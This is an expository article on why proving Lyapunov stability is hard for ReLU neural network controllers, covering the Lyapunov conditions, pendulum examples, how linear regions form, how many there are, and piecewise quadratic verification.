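# Why Lyapunov stability is hard to verify for neural network controllers with many small linear regions

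## What does it take to prove that a neural network controller is stable?

A neural network controller takes in measurements of a machine, such as angles and speeds, and returns a command, such as a motor torque. These controllers perform well on drones and robots, but good performance in trials does not guarantee that the machine will settle where it should from every starting position. The classical way to get that guarantee is to find a Lyapunov function, a function of the machine's state that keeps falling until the machine is at rest, like energy in a system with friction. Checking that the function always falls is harder when the controller is a neural network, because the most common networks consist of many linear pieces, often small and irregular, and the proof has to hold on every piece.

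### The pendulum and its closed loop

The state of a pendulum is a pair of numbers, its angle and its angular speed. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, writes its motion as m l² θ″ + b θ′ + m g l sin θ = u, where θ is the angle from the hanging position, m the mass, l the length, b the friction, g gravity and u the torque from a motor. With the motor off, the pendulum can stay at rest either hanging down or standing upright, and each of these positions is called an equilibrium.

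A controller is a rule that turns the state into a torque. Substituting this rule for u in the equation combines the pendulum and its controller into a single system that evolves on its own, called the closed loop. Every claim about stability is about this closed loop. Tedrake's simplest rule, u = 2 m g l sin θ, reverses gravity, so the upright position behaves as the hanging one did before. A shift of coordinates can always put the equilibrium of interest at the origin, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese point out in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, and the literature follows that convention.

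An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that any trajectory that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down meets this definition because a small push makes it swing only slightly, though it never comes to rest. Asymptotic stability also requires nearby trajectories to converge to the equilibrium. Trajectories can converge to an equilibrium that isn't stable. Tedrake describes a swing-up controller that adds energy to a pendulum until it has just enough to reach the top. The pendulum converges to the upright position, but a slight nudge there can send it around a full circle before it returns.

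The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. For the one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³, the region of attraction of the equilibrium at x = 0 is the interval between −1 and 1. Outside that interval, the cubic term is larger than the linear term and the state diverges to infinity. Few robots can recover from every possible push, so a useful stability proof includes a region of starting states from which convergence is guaranteed.

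### The Lyapunov conditions

Write the closed loop as dx/dt = f(x) in continuous time, or as x_next = f(x) in discrete time, where the state moves in steps. A Lyapunov function V has to satisfy three conditions on the domain under study:

- V(0) = 0 at the equilibrium.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V decreases along trajectories. In continuous time this means ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every state except the origin, where ∇V is the gradient of V. In discrete time it means V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0.

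The last of these, the decrease condition, causes nearly all the difficulty. Some versions of it set a fixed rate. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) requires V to lose at least a given fraction of its value at each step, which makes the convergence exponential. The continuous-time condition needs the gradient of V, while the discrete-time condition only needs V to be continuous, which matters when V has kinks.

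This method is attractive because it doesn't require solving the equations of motion, which involves elliptic integrals even for a frictionless pendulum. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) treats Lyapunov functions as part of a wider family of certificates. A proof rule states the conditions a function must satisfy, and producing a function that satisfies them completes the proof. Computer scientists use a "ranking function" in the same way to prove that a program terminates.

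Control engineers have usually built V by hand from physical energy. For the pendulum with friction and no motor, energy changes at the rate −b θ′², which is never positive but is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily still. Energy therefore narrowly fails the strict condition, and the proof must also show that the pendulum cannot stay still unless it is at an equilibrium.

### An example by hand

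Set all the pendulum's constants to 1, use the gravity-reversing controller, and let x₁ be the lean from upright and x₂ the speed. For small leans sin x₁ is close to x₁, and the closed loop becomes linear:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂.

The energy-like guess x₁² + x₂² changes at the rate −2x₂², which is zero whenever x₂ = 0, the same defect as before. A cross term repairs it. Take

V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² = 1.25x₁² + (x₂ + 0.5x₁)²,

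which is positive everywhere except at the origin. Its rate of change is (3x₁ + x₂)·x₂ + (x₁ + 2x₂)·(−x₁ − x₂) = −x₁² − x₂², negative everywhere except at the origin. At the state (0.4, −0.2), for instance, V is 0.20 and is falling at the rate 0.20.

For a linear closed loop with matrix A, the coefficients of V = xᵀPx can be calculated rather than guessed. The decrease condition becomes the matrix equation PA + AᵀP = −Q, where Q is positive definite (here the identity). Tedrake notes that a solution always exists when the linear system is stable. Solving one small matrix equation therefore settles whether the system is stable over the whole state space, but this method does not work for a neural network controller.

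Suppose the check covers only the box in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The box is not a region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave it while V is falling. At the corner (1, 1), V falls at the rate 2, but the lean grows at the rate 1, so the state immediately leaves the box and enters a region where the decrease condition has not been checked. The remedy is to use a sublevel set, the set of states at which V is at most some value. A trajectory can leave such a set only if V rises, which the decrease condition rules out. Dai and colleagues take the largest sublevel set that fits in the box, which they find by minimising V over the box's boundary. In the example, that minimum is 5/6, at the points (−1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), and the certified region is an ellipse that fills about 59% of the box.

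In discrete time the state moves in jumps, so it can jump past the boundary of the box to a point outside where V is low. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, rule this out by requiring that every next state from the certified set lie in the box. They then certify the part of the box where V is below a threshold, even if the sublevel set extends outside it. In their example, x_next = 0.9x with V = x₁² + x₂² on the same box. V falls by 19% at every step and no state leaves the box, so their method certifies the whole box, while the older one certifies only the circle of radius 1.

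### What a ReLU network does to the state space

The most widely used neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The neuron is off when z is negative and on when z is positive, and in each case its output is an affine function of its inputs, meaning linear plus a constant. A network of these neurons is therefore piecewise affine. It divides the state space into polyhedral pieces, called linear regions, and computes one affine function on each. The list of which neurons are on and off is called the activation pattern.

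Three neurons are enough to see it. Let

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5),

and let the torque be u = −2h₁ − h₂ + h₃. The lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 cut the plane into seven regions:

| h₁, h₂, h₃ | Region | Torque u |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, off | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 0.5 | −2x₁ − x₂ |
| on, on, on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 | −x₁ − 0.5 |
| on, off, off | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ < 0.5 | −2x₁ |
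| on, off, on | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 | −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 |
| off, on, off | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 0.5 | −x₂ |
| off, on, on | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 | x₁ − 0.5 |
| off, off, off | x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 0 |

Three neurons have eight on/off patterns, but the eighth (off, off, on) is impossible because two negative numbers can't add up to more than 0.5. Even this network has a small region, the triangle in the top row, which covers 1/32 of the box from −1 to 1. Networks of practical size have far more small regions.

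Near the top, the upright pendulum with this controller obeys dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂ + u. Where the pattern is (on, off, off), the torque is −2x₁ and the closed loop is the linear system of the worked example, so the same V changes at the same rate, −x₁² − x₂². Where all three neurons are off, as at (−0.5, −0.5), there is no torque. At that point V rises at the rate 1, and the pendulum falls over. The controller therefore fails to stabilize the pendulum, but a check confined to the right-hand side of the plane would not have revealed this.

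### Samples, verifiers and counterexamples

The obvious test is to evaluate the conditions at a large number of states. For a ReLU network this proves nothing about the states in between. Suppose that the samples lie 0.1 apart on a line, and consider

c·[max(0, x − 0.52) − 2·max(0, x − 0.55) + max(0, x − 0.58)].

This function is zero up to 0.52, rises to 0.03c at 0.55, and is zero again from 0.58 onwards. Three extra neurons can therefore add a spike of any height between two neighbouring samples without changing any sampled value, so a valid certificate and an invalid one can agree at every point tested. Tedrake remarks that sampling can work when combined with smoothness assumptions, which amount to a bound on how fast the function can change. Even then, the number of samples needed rises steeply with dimension. A grid of spacing 0.1 on the box has 441 points for a pendulum and about 7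 × 10¹⁵ for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) described by 12 state variables.

Simulation has the same gap. Dai and colleagues simulated their neural controller for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane from 10,000 random starting states, and it reached the goal from 9,996. These runs don't show where else in the six-dimensional state space the controller fails.

A verifier is a program that checks the conditions over a whole continuous set of states. It is sound if it never accepts a false certificate, and complete if it decides every case when given enough time. A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, a program that computes a guaranteed upper bound on the rate of change of V is sound, because the rate must be negative whenever the bound is. But if the true maximum rate is −0.1 and the computed bound is +0.3, the program cannot decide whether the certificate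 is valid, even though it is. To be complete, the program needs a way to tighten the bound, usually by splitting the set of states into smaller parts.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that their verifier is sound and complete, assuming this splitting can continue without limit. Their program does not check a ball of radius 10⁻⁶ around the equilibrium, because V's rate of change is zero at the equilibrium and floating-point arithmetic cannot exclude that one point exactly. Excluding such a ball is standard practice, so a computed proof usually covers slightly less than the theorem behind it.

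When a certificate fails, a good verifier returns a counterexample, which is a state where it fails. Counterexample-guided training uses these states to improve the certificate. A training program fits a candidate V, and sometimes the controller with it, by penalising violations at sampled states. The verifier then searches the whole domain and adds any violating states to the training set. Fitting and verification repeat until the verifier finds no violations. Yarbrough and colleagues show an early candidate with 8 neurons and 16 linear regions, 10 of which contained violations. The system's trajectories still converge to the origin, so only the certificate was at fault, and more training could fix it.

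The loop is not guaranteed to end. Dai and colleagues warn that training on a finite set of states can overfit to those states and cause large violations elsewhere. In their tests, the loop took 8.4 seconds on average for a pendulum but did not finish within five days for a 12-state quadrotor. An alternative that reduces the worst violation directly, without a training set, took 65.7 hours on the quadrotor. They attribute the difference to overfitting but call the comparison inconclusive, and the quadrotor comparison rests on only three runs. Yang and colleagues instead guide training with a search for violations that takes little compute, and run the more computationally demanding verifier only at the end.

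### Three places for a network

In such a proof, the controller, the model of the dynamics and the Lyapunov function V may each be a neural network. The dynamics model is a network when engineers learn the machine's behaviour from data instead of deriving it from physics. Dai and colleagues use ReLU-type networks for all three. To find V at the next state, the controller computes a command, the model computes the next state from it, and V is evaluated there. This whole chain is also piecewise affine, and every network in it contributes region boundaries. Yarbrough and colleagues use a ReLU network only for V. Their dynamics are exact equations, and their controllers, for an inverted pendulum and a two-joint robot arm, are smooth networks. They also test systems without a controller, such as a model of an epidemic. They use networks from aviation, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance system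 ACAS Xu, only to count regions, not to prove stability.

If the dynamics are modeled by a learned network, a stability proof applies to the real machine only as far as that network is accurate. Dai and colleagues' learned model of a 12-state quadrotor had a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ in their other examples, because a more accurate network would have been too large for their verifier. The Lyapunov function V always decreased in simulations with the learned model but sometimes increased in simulations with the physical equations, although the quadrotor still reached its goal every time.

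## How does training leave a ReLU network with so many small linear regions?

Every neuron in a ReLU network adds a boundary to the state space at the states where it switches between off and on. A network with a few dozen neurons therefore has hundreds of linear regions before training begins. Training moves the boundaries to fit the data, but the usual objectives do not remove boundaries or keep them apart. Researchers have found far fewer regions in trained networks than the theoretical maximum, but the number still grows steeply with the number of state variables.

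### Straight boundaries and bent ones

A first-layer neuron switches on or off at the states x where its weighted sum w·x + b equals zero. These states form a straight line in a two-dimensional state space and, in general, a hyperplane, which is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the state space.

A second-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, which are a different affine function of the state in each first-layer region. The neuron's boundary is therefore straight within each region but can change direction from one region to the next. *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (Robinson, Rasheed and San, 2019) shows that the boundary stays continuous and bends where it crosses the boundaries of earlier layers.

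The three-neuron controller from the previous section, with torque u = −2h₁ − h₂ + h₃, illustrates this if we add a second-layer neuron with z = −u − 0.6, which switches on when the torque falls below −0.6. Where only h₁ is on, the new neuron's boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.3, which runs up to (0.3, 0), where h₂ switches on. The boundary then follows 2x₁ + x₂ = 0.6 to (0.1, 0.4), where h₃ switches on, and continues straight up along x₁ = 0.1. A separate piece of the same neuron's boundary comes in from the left along x₂ = 0.6 and turns upwards at (−0.1, 0.6).

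This single neuron cuts five of the seven regions in two, making twelve. The smallest region is now a triangle that covers 1% of the box from −1 to 1, down from about 3% before. The boundary of a neuron in a later layer can also close on itself. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The second-layer neuron's boundary is a ring of six segments, which cuts six of the seven first-layer regions in two, making thirteen.

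Later layers can split the regions formed by earlier layers but cannot merge two activation patterns into one. Yarbrough and colleagues describe the result as a tree, in which every region of one layer lies inside exactly one region of the layer before.

### How many regions are possible?

For one layer, Zaslavsky's formula gives the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make in a space of d dimensions:

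C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j hyperplanes out of n. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the example. Hyperplanes reach the maximum when they are in general position, which means that no two are parallel and no more than d of them meet at a point.

A ReLU network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, 15 in the first layer and 5 in the second, can have at most 1,936 linear regions. The first layer can divide the input space into at most 1 + 15 + 105 = 121 regions. Inside each of these, the five second-layer boundaries are straight, so they can cut it into at most 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 parts, which gives a total of at most 121 × 16 = 1,936.

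Repeating this argument layer by layer gives bounds for deep networks. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, the maximum number of regions grows no faster than n^(dL) and at least as fast as (n/d)^((L−1)d) · n^d. With two inputs and ten neurons per layer, each extra layer multiplies the upper bound by 100 and the lower bound by 25. Both bounds are exponential in the depth and in the number of inputs.

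The region boundaries are more constrained when a ReLU network serves as the Lyapunov function V. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the equilibrium must lie at a corner of the regions, and they expect many boundaries to meet there. Eight lines in general position make 37 regions, but eight lines through a single point make 16, the same number as in their 8-neuron candidate from the previous section.

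### The pendulum network of Robinson, Rasheed and San

Robinson and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 15 and 5 neurons on the motion of a damped pendulum,

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ − (d/m) θ′,

with g = 9.81, length L = 5, mass m = 1 and damping d = 0.1. The network's inputs are the angle and the angular speed, and its outputs approximate the rates at which they change. It is therefore a model of the dynamics, not a controller, and the pendulum has no motor.

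They drew 50,000 random states for training, with angles uniform between −π and π and speeds from the normal distribution N(0, 5), and calculated the true rates of change from the equation. They then trained the network for 50 passes through the data with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.003. The final root mean square error was 1.615 × 10⁻⁴.

The trained network has 116 linear regions, about 6% of the maximum of 1,936. This is fewer than the 121 regions that fifteen lines in general position make when they cut the whole plane, most likely because the count covers a limited range of states and nearly parallel lines cross far outside it.

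The layout of the boundaries partly follows the physics. Several vertical boundaries, each at a nearly fixed angle, separate large sheets that approximate the sine curve. Horizontal boundaries cluster around θ = 0, and Robinson and colleagues think these keep the output's slope with respect to speed constant, as the linear damping term requires. Many small regions lie between the closely packed boundaries. The researchers call these regions highly redundant because they contribute little to the shape of the output.

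They also simulated the learned pendulum from a starting angle of π/4 and compared it with the true one. The learned pendulum swings slightly higher on one side and appears to settle slightly away from the true equilibrium. They attribute this to the network having no built-in conservation of energy. A simpler reason is that training minimizes the average error, and nothing forces the output to be exactly zero at the origin.

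Even a small offset can break a Lyapunov proof. The restoring acceleration near the bottom is 1.96 times the angle, so an error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ in the learned acceleration at θ = 0 moves the learned equilibrium by about 8 × 10⁻⁵ radians. That is about 80 times the radius of the ball that Yarbrough and colleagues leave unchecked. A Lyapunov function centred on the true equilibrium would then fail the decrease condition for the learned model at states outside that ball.

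The paper notes that the small regions can make stability analysis challenging, because such an analysis typically tracks the possible transitions between regions. It does not attempt the analysis or measure how much harder the small regions make it. It also does not report the areas of the regions or test whether removing the small ones changes the output. The experiment uses one network with two inputs, and the evidence that the small regions are redundant is how the plotted surfaces look.

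### What the training objective leaves out

The standard loss for tasks such as fitting a pendulum's motion is the mean squared error (Lundby, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022, *Sparse deep neural networks for modeling aluminum electrolysis dynamics*). It is the average, over the training samples, of the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one. The loss depends only on the outputs at the samples, so two networks with the same outputs there have the same loss, even if one has ten regions and the other ten thousand.

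Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, uses a reward instead. The reward depends on the states the controller visits and the commands it gives there, and it contains no term for the number, size or shape of the regions either.

Near-duplicate neurons show what follows from this. Consider the function

½·max(0, x − 0.50) + ½·max(0, x − 0.51).

The function has three linear regions, and the middle one is only 0.01 wide. A single neuron, max(0, x − 0.505), gives the same output outside that interval and differs by at most 0.0025 inside it. Between 0 and 1, the root mean square difference is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, slightly less than the pendulum network's entire error. Merging the two neurons would hardly change the loss, so gradient descent has almost no tendency to merge them.

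In the plane, a pair of nearly duplicate neurons can produce the crowded pattern of small regions that Robinson and colleagues describe. If two of 15 lines run close together without crossing, the other 13 can cut the strip between them into 14 thin regions. The second layer then cuts some of these again.

Engineers often add a penalty on the size of the weights, but this does not penalise small regions directly. Halving a neuron's weights w and bias b leaves its boundary w·x + b = 0 unchanged, and doubling its outgoing weights restores the output. A penalty that drives weights to exactly zero can reduce the number of regions, and Lundby and colleagues use one for that purpose.

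They also argue that even a fairly small dense network has several orders of magnitude more regions than a physical system yields data samples. Whether this holds depends on the number of inputs. Their aluminium-smelting process has eight states and five control inputs, and with those 13 inputs a single layer of 20 neurons can make up to 988,116 regions. The pendulum network, by contrast, has 50,000 samples for 116 regions, an average of more than 400 per region. When regions outnumber samples, most regions contain no data. In those empty regions, the loss constrains the network only indirectly, through weights that also affect its output elsewhere.

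### Typical networks stay far below the maximum

The bounds above describe the best possible arrangement of boundaries, which training does not tend to find. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that for networks with random initial weights, the average number of activation patterns is bounded by the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. This bound does not depend on depth, so it is the same for 32 neurons in four layers as for 32 neurons in one. In their experiments, the bound remained tight during training, even when the task was to memorise data, which should increase the number of patterns.

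More recent exact counts agree with this picture. Gaines and Bi trained networks on synthetic clustering problems and enumerated every region. The table compares the average number of regions over five trained networks with four inputs to Zaslavsky's number for a single layer with the same total number of neurons, and to the upper bound from multiplying the layers' maximum region counts.

| Hidden layers | Regions counted | Single layer, same number of neurons | Layer-by-layer maximum |
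|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 neurons | 2,245 | 2,517 | 26,569 |
| 2 of 16 neurons | 42,243 | 41,449 | 6.3 million |
| 3 of 16 neurons | about 223,000 | 213,053 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4 of 16 neurons | about 624,000 | 679,121 | 4.0 × 10¹³ |

The layer-by-layer maximum is about 12 times the count in the first row and more than 60 million times the count in the last. The single-layer number is within about 12% of the count in every row. The two differ more with five inputs, where the networks with four layers of 16 neurons averaged 5.0 million regions and a single layer of 64 would have 8.3 million.

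The practical maximum for a small controller is therefore much smaller than the theoretical one, but it still grows quickly with the dimension of the state space. A single layer of 64 neurons makes at most 2,081 regions for a pendulum with two state variables, but can make about 4 × 10¹² for a quadrotor with 12. Gaines and Bi tried to enumerate the regions of a network with 128 neurons that predicted house prices from eight inputs, but stopped after 8 million because a complete enumeration was intractable.

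### What changes during training

In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) tested whether a controller acquires more regions in the states it visits most often, as might be expected since smaller regions allow finer control. They trained controllers for four simulated walking and swimming robots, using 18 network layouts with 32 to 192 neurons. Each training run lasted 2 million time steps and used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. During training, they counted the region boundaries that the robot's path through the state space crossed.

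Training raised the number of crossings between linear regions by about 50% along a fixed path taken from the finished controller, so the untrained network already had about two-thirds of the final number. By the end of training, paths made by random actions had a similar density of crossings, so training did not concentrate the regions in the states that a good controller visits. The number of crossings per neuron per unit of path length was the same to within 30% for all network layouts, though slightly higher in deeper networks.

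The density changed differently under other training methods. With SAC, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, it started high, dropped quickly and then rose as it had under PPO. When a network learned to copy an expert controller's actions, the density did not generally increase, and the network's paths crossed far fewer boundaries. Cohan and colleagues suggest that this is because the copying network has data from the whole range of states from the start and because it begins from different initial weights, but they did not separate the two causes.

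These measurements come from actual controllers, so they are the closest evidence to the stability problem. However, they are counts along one-dimensional paths and don't measure the area or shape of a region. Most of the tasks were also cyclic movements such as running, although a lunar-landing task gave similar results.

Later work on image classifiers also tracked the areas and shapes of linear regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained a network with five layers of 64 neurons on a two-dimensional data set under four objectives. The network had 9,232 regions when trained as an ordinary classifier. When trained by self-distillation, in which it learns to give matching outputs for altered versions of the same input, it had 3,602, and the average region was more than twice as large.

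Classifiers with more regions were not reliably more accurate. Muthivhi and van Zyl also trained classifiers on pictures of clothing and counted the regions on a two-dimensional slice through the space of images. The ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and was 80.1% accurate. Training with the triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes apart, gave 41,413 regions and 82.0% accuracy. A training objective can therefore greatly change the number of regions even if it has no term for them.

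*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines local complexity as the average density of a network's non-linearities over a data set. It proves that local complexity is bounded above by the ranks of the weight matrices and by the representation cost, which measures how large the weights must be to represent the function. Training that keeps these quantities low would also limit the density of the boundaries between linear regions near the data, but two boundaries could still lie close together.

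### Do all the regions matter?

The number of linear regions depends on how a region is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes six definitions, including activation regions, convex regions and affine regions. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a case where the definitions differ. If a whole layer is off, the network can compute the same affine function across several neighbouring activation patterns.

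The second-layer neuron added to the controller above shows this on a small scale. Suppose the network's only output is this neuron's output, max(0, z). There are twelve activation patterns, but in six of them the neuron is off and the output is zero. These six regions form one connected area, so the network has only seven distinct affine pieces. A verifier that checks each activation pattern separately would need twelve checks when seven might be enough, though the merged area is not convex and harder to describe.

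Neighbouring regions can also compute almost the same function. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, measured this in large image classifiers. They moved in a straight line from one image to another and compared the network's output along the way with a linear interpolation between its outputs at the two images. The area between the two curves measures how far the network is from linear along that path.

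Gamba and colleagues then trained versions of an image classifier with increasing width on data in which 20% of the labels were noisy. The density of regions grew steadily with width, but the measured non-linearity rose at first and then fell in the largest networks. This supports Robinson and colleagues' remark that many small regions are redundant, although image classifiers are much larger than a typical controller and have many more inputs. Gamba and colleagues also found that about 2% of the regions along their lines were no longer than 10⁻⁶, the smallest step their algorithm takes.

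A small region can be unsafe to skip even when regions are redundant on average, as the narrow spike in the previous section showed. The measure used by Gamba and colleagues adds up deviations along a line, so a narrow region with an extreme slope could contribute very little to it.

Individual regions have fairly simple shapes. Gaines and Bi prove that, for all but exceptional choices of weights, a network with d input dimensions has at most 2d neighbours per region on average, whatever its width and depth. This bound is four for a pendulum and 24 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The regions that Muthivhi and van Zyl measured in two dimensions averaged about 3.5 sides, consistent with the theorem. Regions that contain training data tend to have more neighbours than the rest, which Gaines and Bi say still needs an explanation.

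The elongation of the regions is less certain. Muthivhi and van Zyl measured each region by the rectangle that encloses it, and for the ordinary classifier on two-dimensional data, their average corresponds to a rectangle about 1.6 times as long as it is wide. But the rectangles' sides are parallel to the axes, so the rectangle around a thin diagonal region can be a square. The average therefore probably understates how thin many regions are.

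## Why do small regions make a Lyapunov check hard?

Each linear region adds conditions to a Lyapunov proof, and in discrete time the number of conditions can grow quadratically with the number of regions. Small irregularities in the controller's output also matter most near the equilibrium, where the decrease condition has almost no margin. In the worst case, every known method for checking a ReLU Lyapunov function takes exponential time, although this result is less informative about controllers with few inputs.

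### One matrix per region

For a linear closed loop, a single matrix P gives a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx. A piecewise affine closed loop has a different matrix Aᵢ in each region. The simplest extension is to find one P that makes AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ negative definite in every region. Each region adds a linear matrix inequality, a condition that convex optimization handles efficiently.

Some stable systems have no such P. Johansson and Rantzer (1996), in *Computation of Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, give an example with two regions:

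| Region | dx₁/dt | dx₂/dt |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0 | −5x₁ − 4x₂ | −x₁ − 2x₂ |
| x₁ > 0 | −2x₁ − 4x₂ | 20x₁ − 2x₂ |

No single quadratic function decreases on both sides, but a function with a different quadratic on each side can. One such function is V = x₁² + 3x₂² on the left and V = 10x₁² + 3x₂² on the right. The two formulas agree where x₁ = 0, so V is continuous. Its rate of change is −10x₁² − 14x₁x₂ − 12x₂² on the left and −40x₁² + 40x₁x₂ − 12x₂² on the right, and both rates are negative everywhere except at the origin.

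Johansson and Rantzer's piecewise quadratic method does this for any number of regions. It gives each region its own matrix Pᵢ, and the matrices of neighbouring regions may differ only by terms that vanish on the shared boundary, as 9x₁² does here. Where the dynamics include constant terms, the method appends a 1 to the state vector, so a pendulum needs 3 × 3 matrices.

The inequality for region i only has to hold inside region i, and the method uses the S-procedure to take advantage of this. The region is the set where certain affine expressions, one per side, are all non-negative, so products of these expressions are also non-negative there. The solver looks for a non-negative combination of these products that it can add to V's rate of change while keeping the sum negative everywhere. If it finds one, the rate itself must be negative inside the region. A valid V may exist even when the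 solver finds no suitable combination, so a failed search does not show that the system is unstable.

In continuous time, the method needs two inequalities per region, one for positivity and one for decrease. The pendulum network of Robinson and colleagues outputs rates of change and has 116 regions, so it would need 232 inequalities.

### Counting transitions

In discrete time, the state can jump from one region to another that is not its neighbour. If it starts in region i and lands in region j, the decrease condition compares V before the jump, computed with Pᵢ, to V after it, computed with Pⱼ:

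(Aᵢx)ᵀPⱼ(Aᵢx) − xᵀPᵢx < 0

for every state x in region i that lands in region j. There is one such inequality for each possible transition, including transitions from a region to itself. Mignone, Ferrari-Trecate and Morari (2000), in *Stability and Stabilization of Piecewise Affine and Hybrid Systems*, developed algorithms for the discrete-time case, both for analysing a system and for designing a controller. V no longer has to be continuous, as Ferrari-Trecate, Cuzzola and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine and Hybrid Systems*, showed.

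Replacing the pendulum network's rates of change with short time steps would keep the same 116 regions but allow up to 116² = 13,456 transitions. The 116 matrices contain only 696 unknowns, but the S-procedure adds many more because each transition involves the sides of two regions. With four sides per region, each transition has eight expressions and 36 products, which makes about 480,000 multipliers for all the transitions. The solver must also find all the matrices together, since each one appears in many inequalities.

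Most transitions between regions are usually impossible, because one time step moves the state only a short way. A small linear program can test whether any state in region i lands in region j, and the impossible pairs can be skipped. The number of pairs left depends on the shape of the regions as well as their number.

Suppose a closed loop rotates the state by 90 degrees around the origin and shrinks it by 10% at each step. If the box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate is divided into 100 vertical strips, each strip maps to a horizontal band that crosses 90 of them, which gives 9,000 transitions. Dividing the box into 100 squares gives only 324. The number of transitions can therefore approach the square of the number of regions when the regions are long and thin, but stays a small multiple of the number of regions when they are compact. Robinson and colleagues' warning about small regions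 is based on this number of transitions.

All this applies only to the search for V. Once V is fixed, the inequalities no longer share unknowns, so a computer can check them in parallel.

### Thin regions and rounding errors

Thin regions also amplify numerical errors. If two boundary lines cross at an angle of 0.001 radians, shifting one of them by 10⁻⁹ moves their crossing point by about 10⁻⁶. This error affects any test that evaluates V at the corners of regions.

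A program that lists regions also needs a rule for deciding whether a candidate region exists. The algorithm of Yarbrough and colleagues computes the largest ball that fits inside the candidate and skips it if the radius is below a tolerance. The tolerance could be zero in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the program may skip a real region that is thin enough and never check the decrease condition there. The proof then doesn't cover every state, though the practical harm is probably small because V is continuous. If V has a slope of 100, for example, it changes by only 10⁻⁷ across a strip 10⁻⁹ wide.

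Thin regions cause a different problem for the piecewise quadratic method. In a strip 0.01 wide, changing the coefficient of the squared distance across the strip by 4,000 can change V by as little as 0.1. In discrete time only the values of V matter, so the conditions barely determine that coefficient. The solver then has to handle some unknowns thousands of times larger than others, which makes its results less accurate.

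### The margin vanishes at the equilibrium

A Lyapunov function proves stability with some margin to spare, and the margin shows how much controller error the proof can tolerate. Suppose that an ideal controller makes a smooth V decrease at a rate of at least a|x|², where |x| is the distance from the equilibrium. Suppose also that the gradient of V is at most b|x|, and that an error in the command changes the state's velocity by at most G times the error. If the network's command differs from the ideal one by at most e, then

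dV/dt ≤ −a|x|² + b|x|·G·e.

The right-hand side is negative only where |x| > bGe/a. The upright pendulum from the earlier worked example has a = 1, G = 1 and b of about 3.6, which we round up to 4. With a torque error of up to e = 0.01, this bound guarantees decrease only where |x| > 0.04.

| Distance from equilibrium | Guaranteed decrease, a·distance² | Largest effect of the error, bGe·distance |
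|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

Far from the equilibrium, small irregularities in the controller hardly matter if V is smooth. At distance 1, the error uses up at most 4% of the margin. The bound depends on how far the command is from the ideal one, not on the network's slope or number of regions. A thousand thin regions that together change the torque by less than 0.01 do no more harm than a single region with the same error. The tall spike from the first section is different because its error is large.

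Near the equilibrium, the same error can invalidate the proof. For example, a constant torque error of 0.01 makes V rise at the state (0.005, 0.01). With this error, the closed loop comes to rest at a lean of 0.01 instead of at the origin, so no Lyapunov function centred on the origin can be valid.

The decrease condition holds all the way to the origin only if the error shrinks at least in proportion to the distance from the origin. In this example, the error must stay below a quarter of |x|. A ReLU controller can satisfy this if its command is exactly right at the origin and its gains are close enough to the ideal ones in every region that touches the origin. The controller must therefore be much more accurate in those few regions than elsewhere, but a training loss that averages over the whole state space gives them little weight.

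### The excluded ball

The vanishing margin also explains why verifiers leave a small ball around the equilibrium unchecked. Even when the controller is exactly right, computed bounds on V's rate of change have some slack, and close enough to the equilibrium this slack exceeds the margin.

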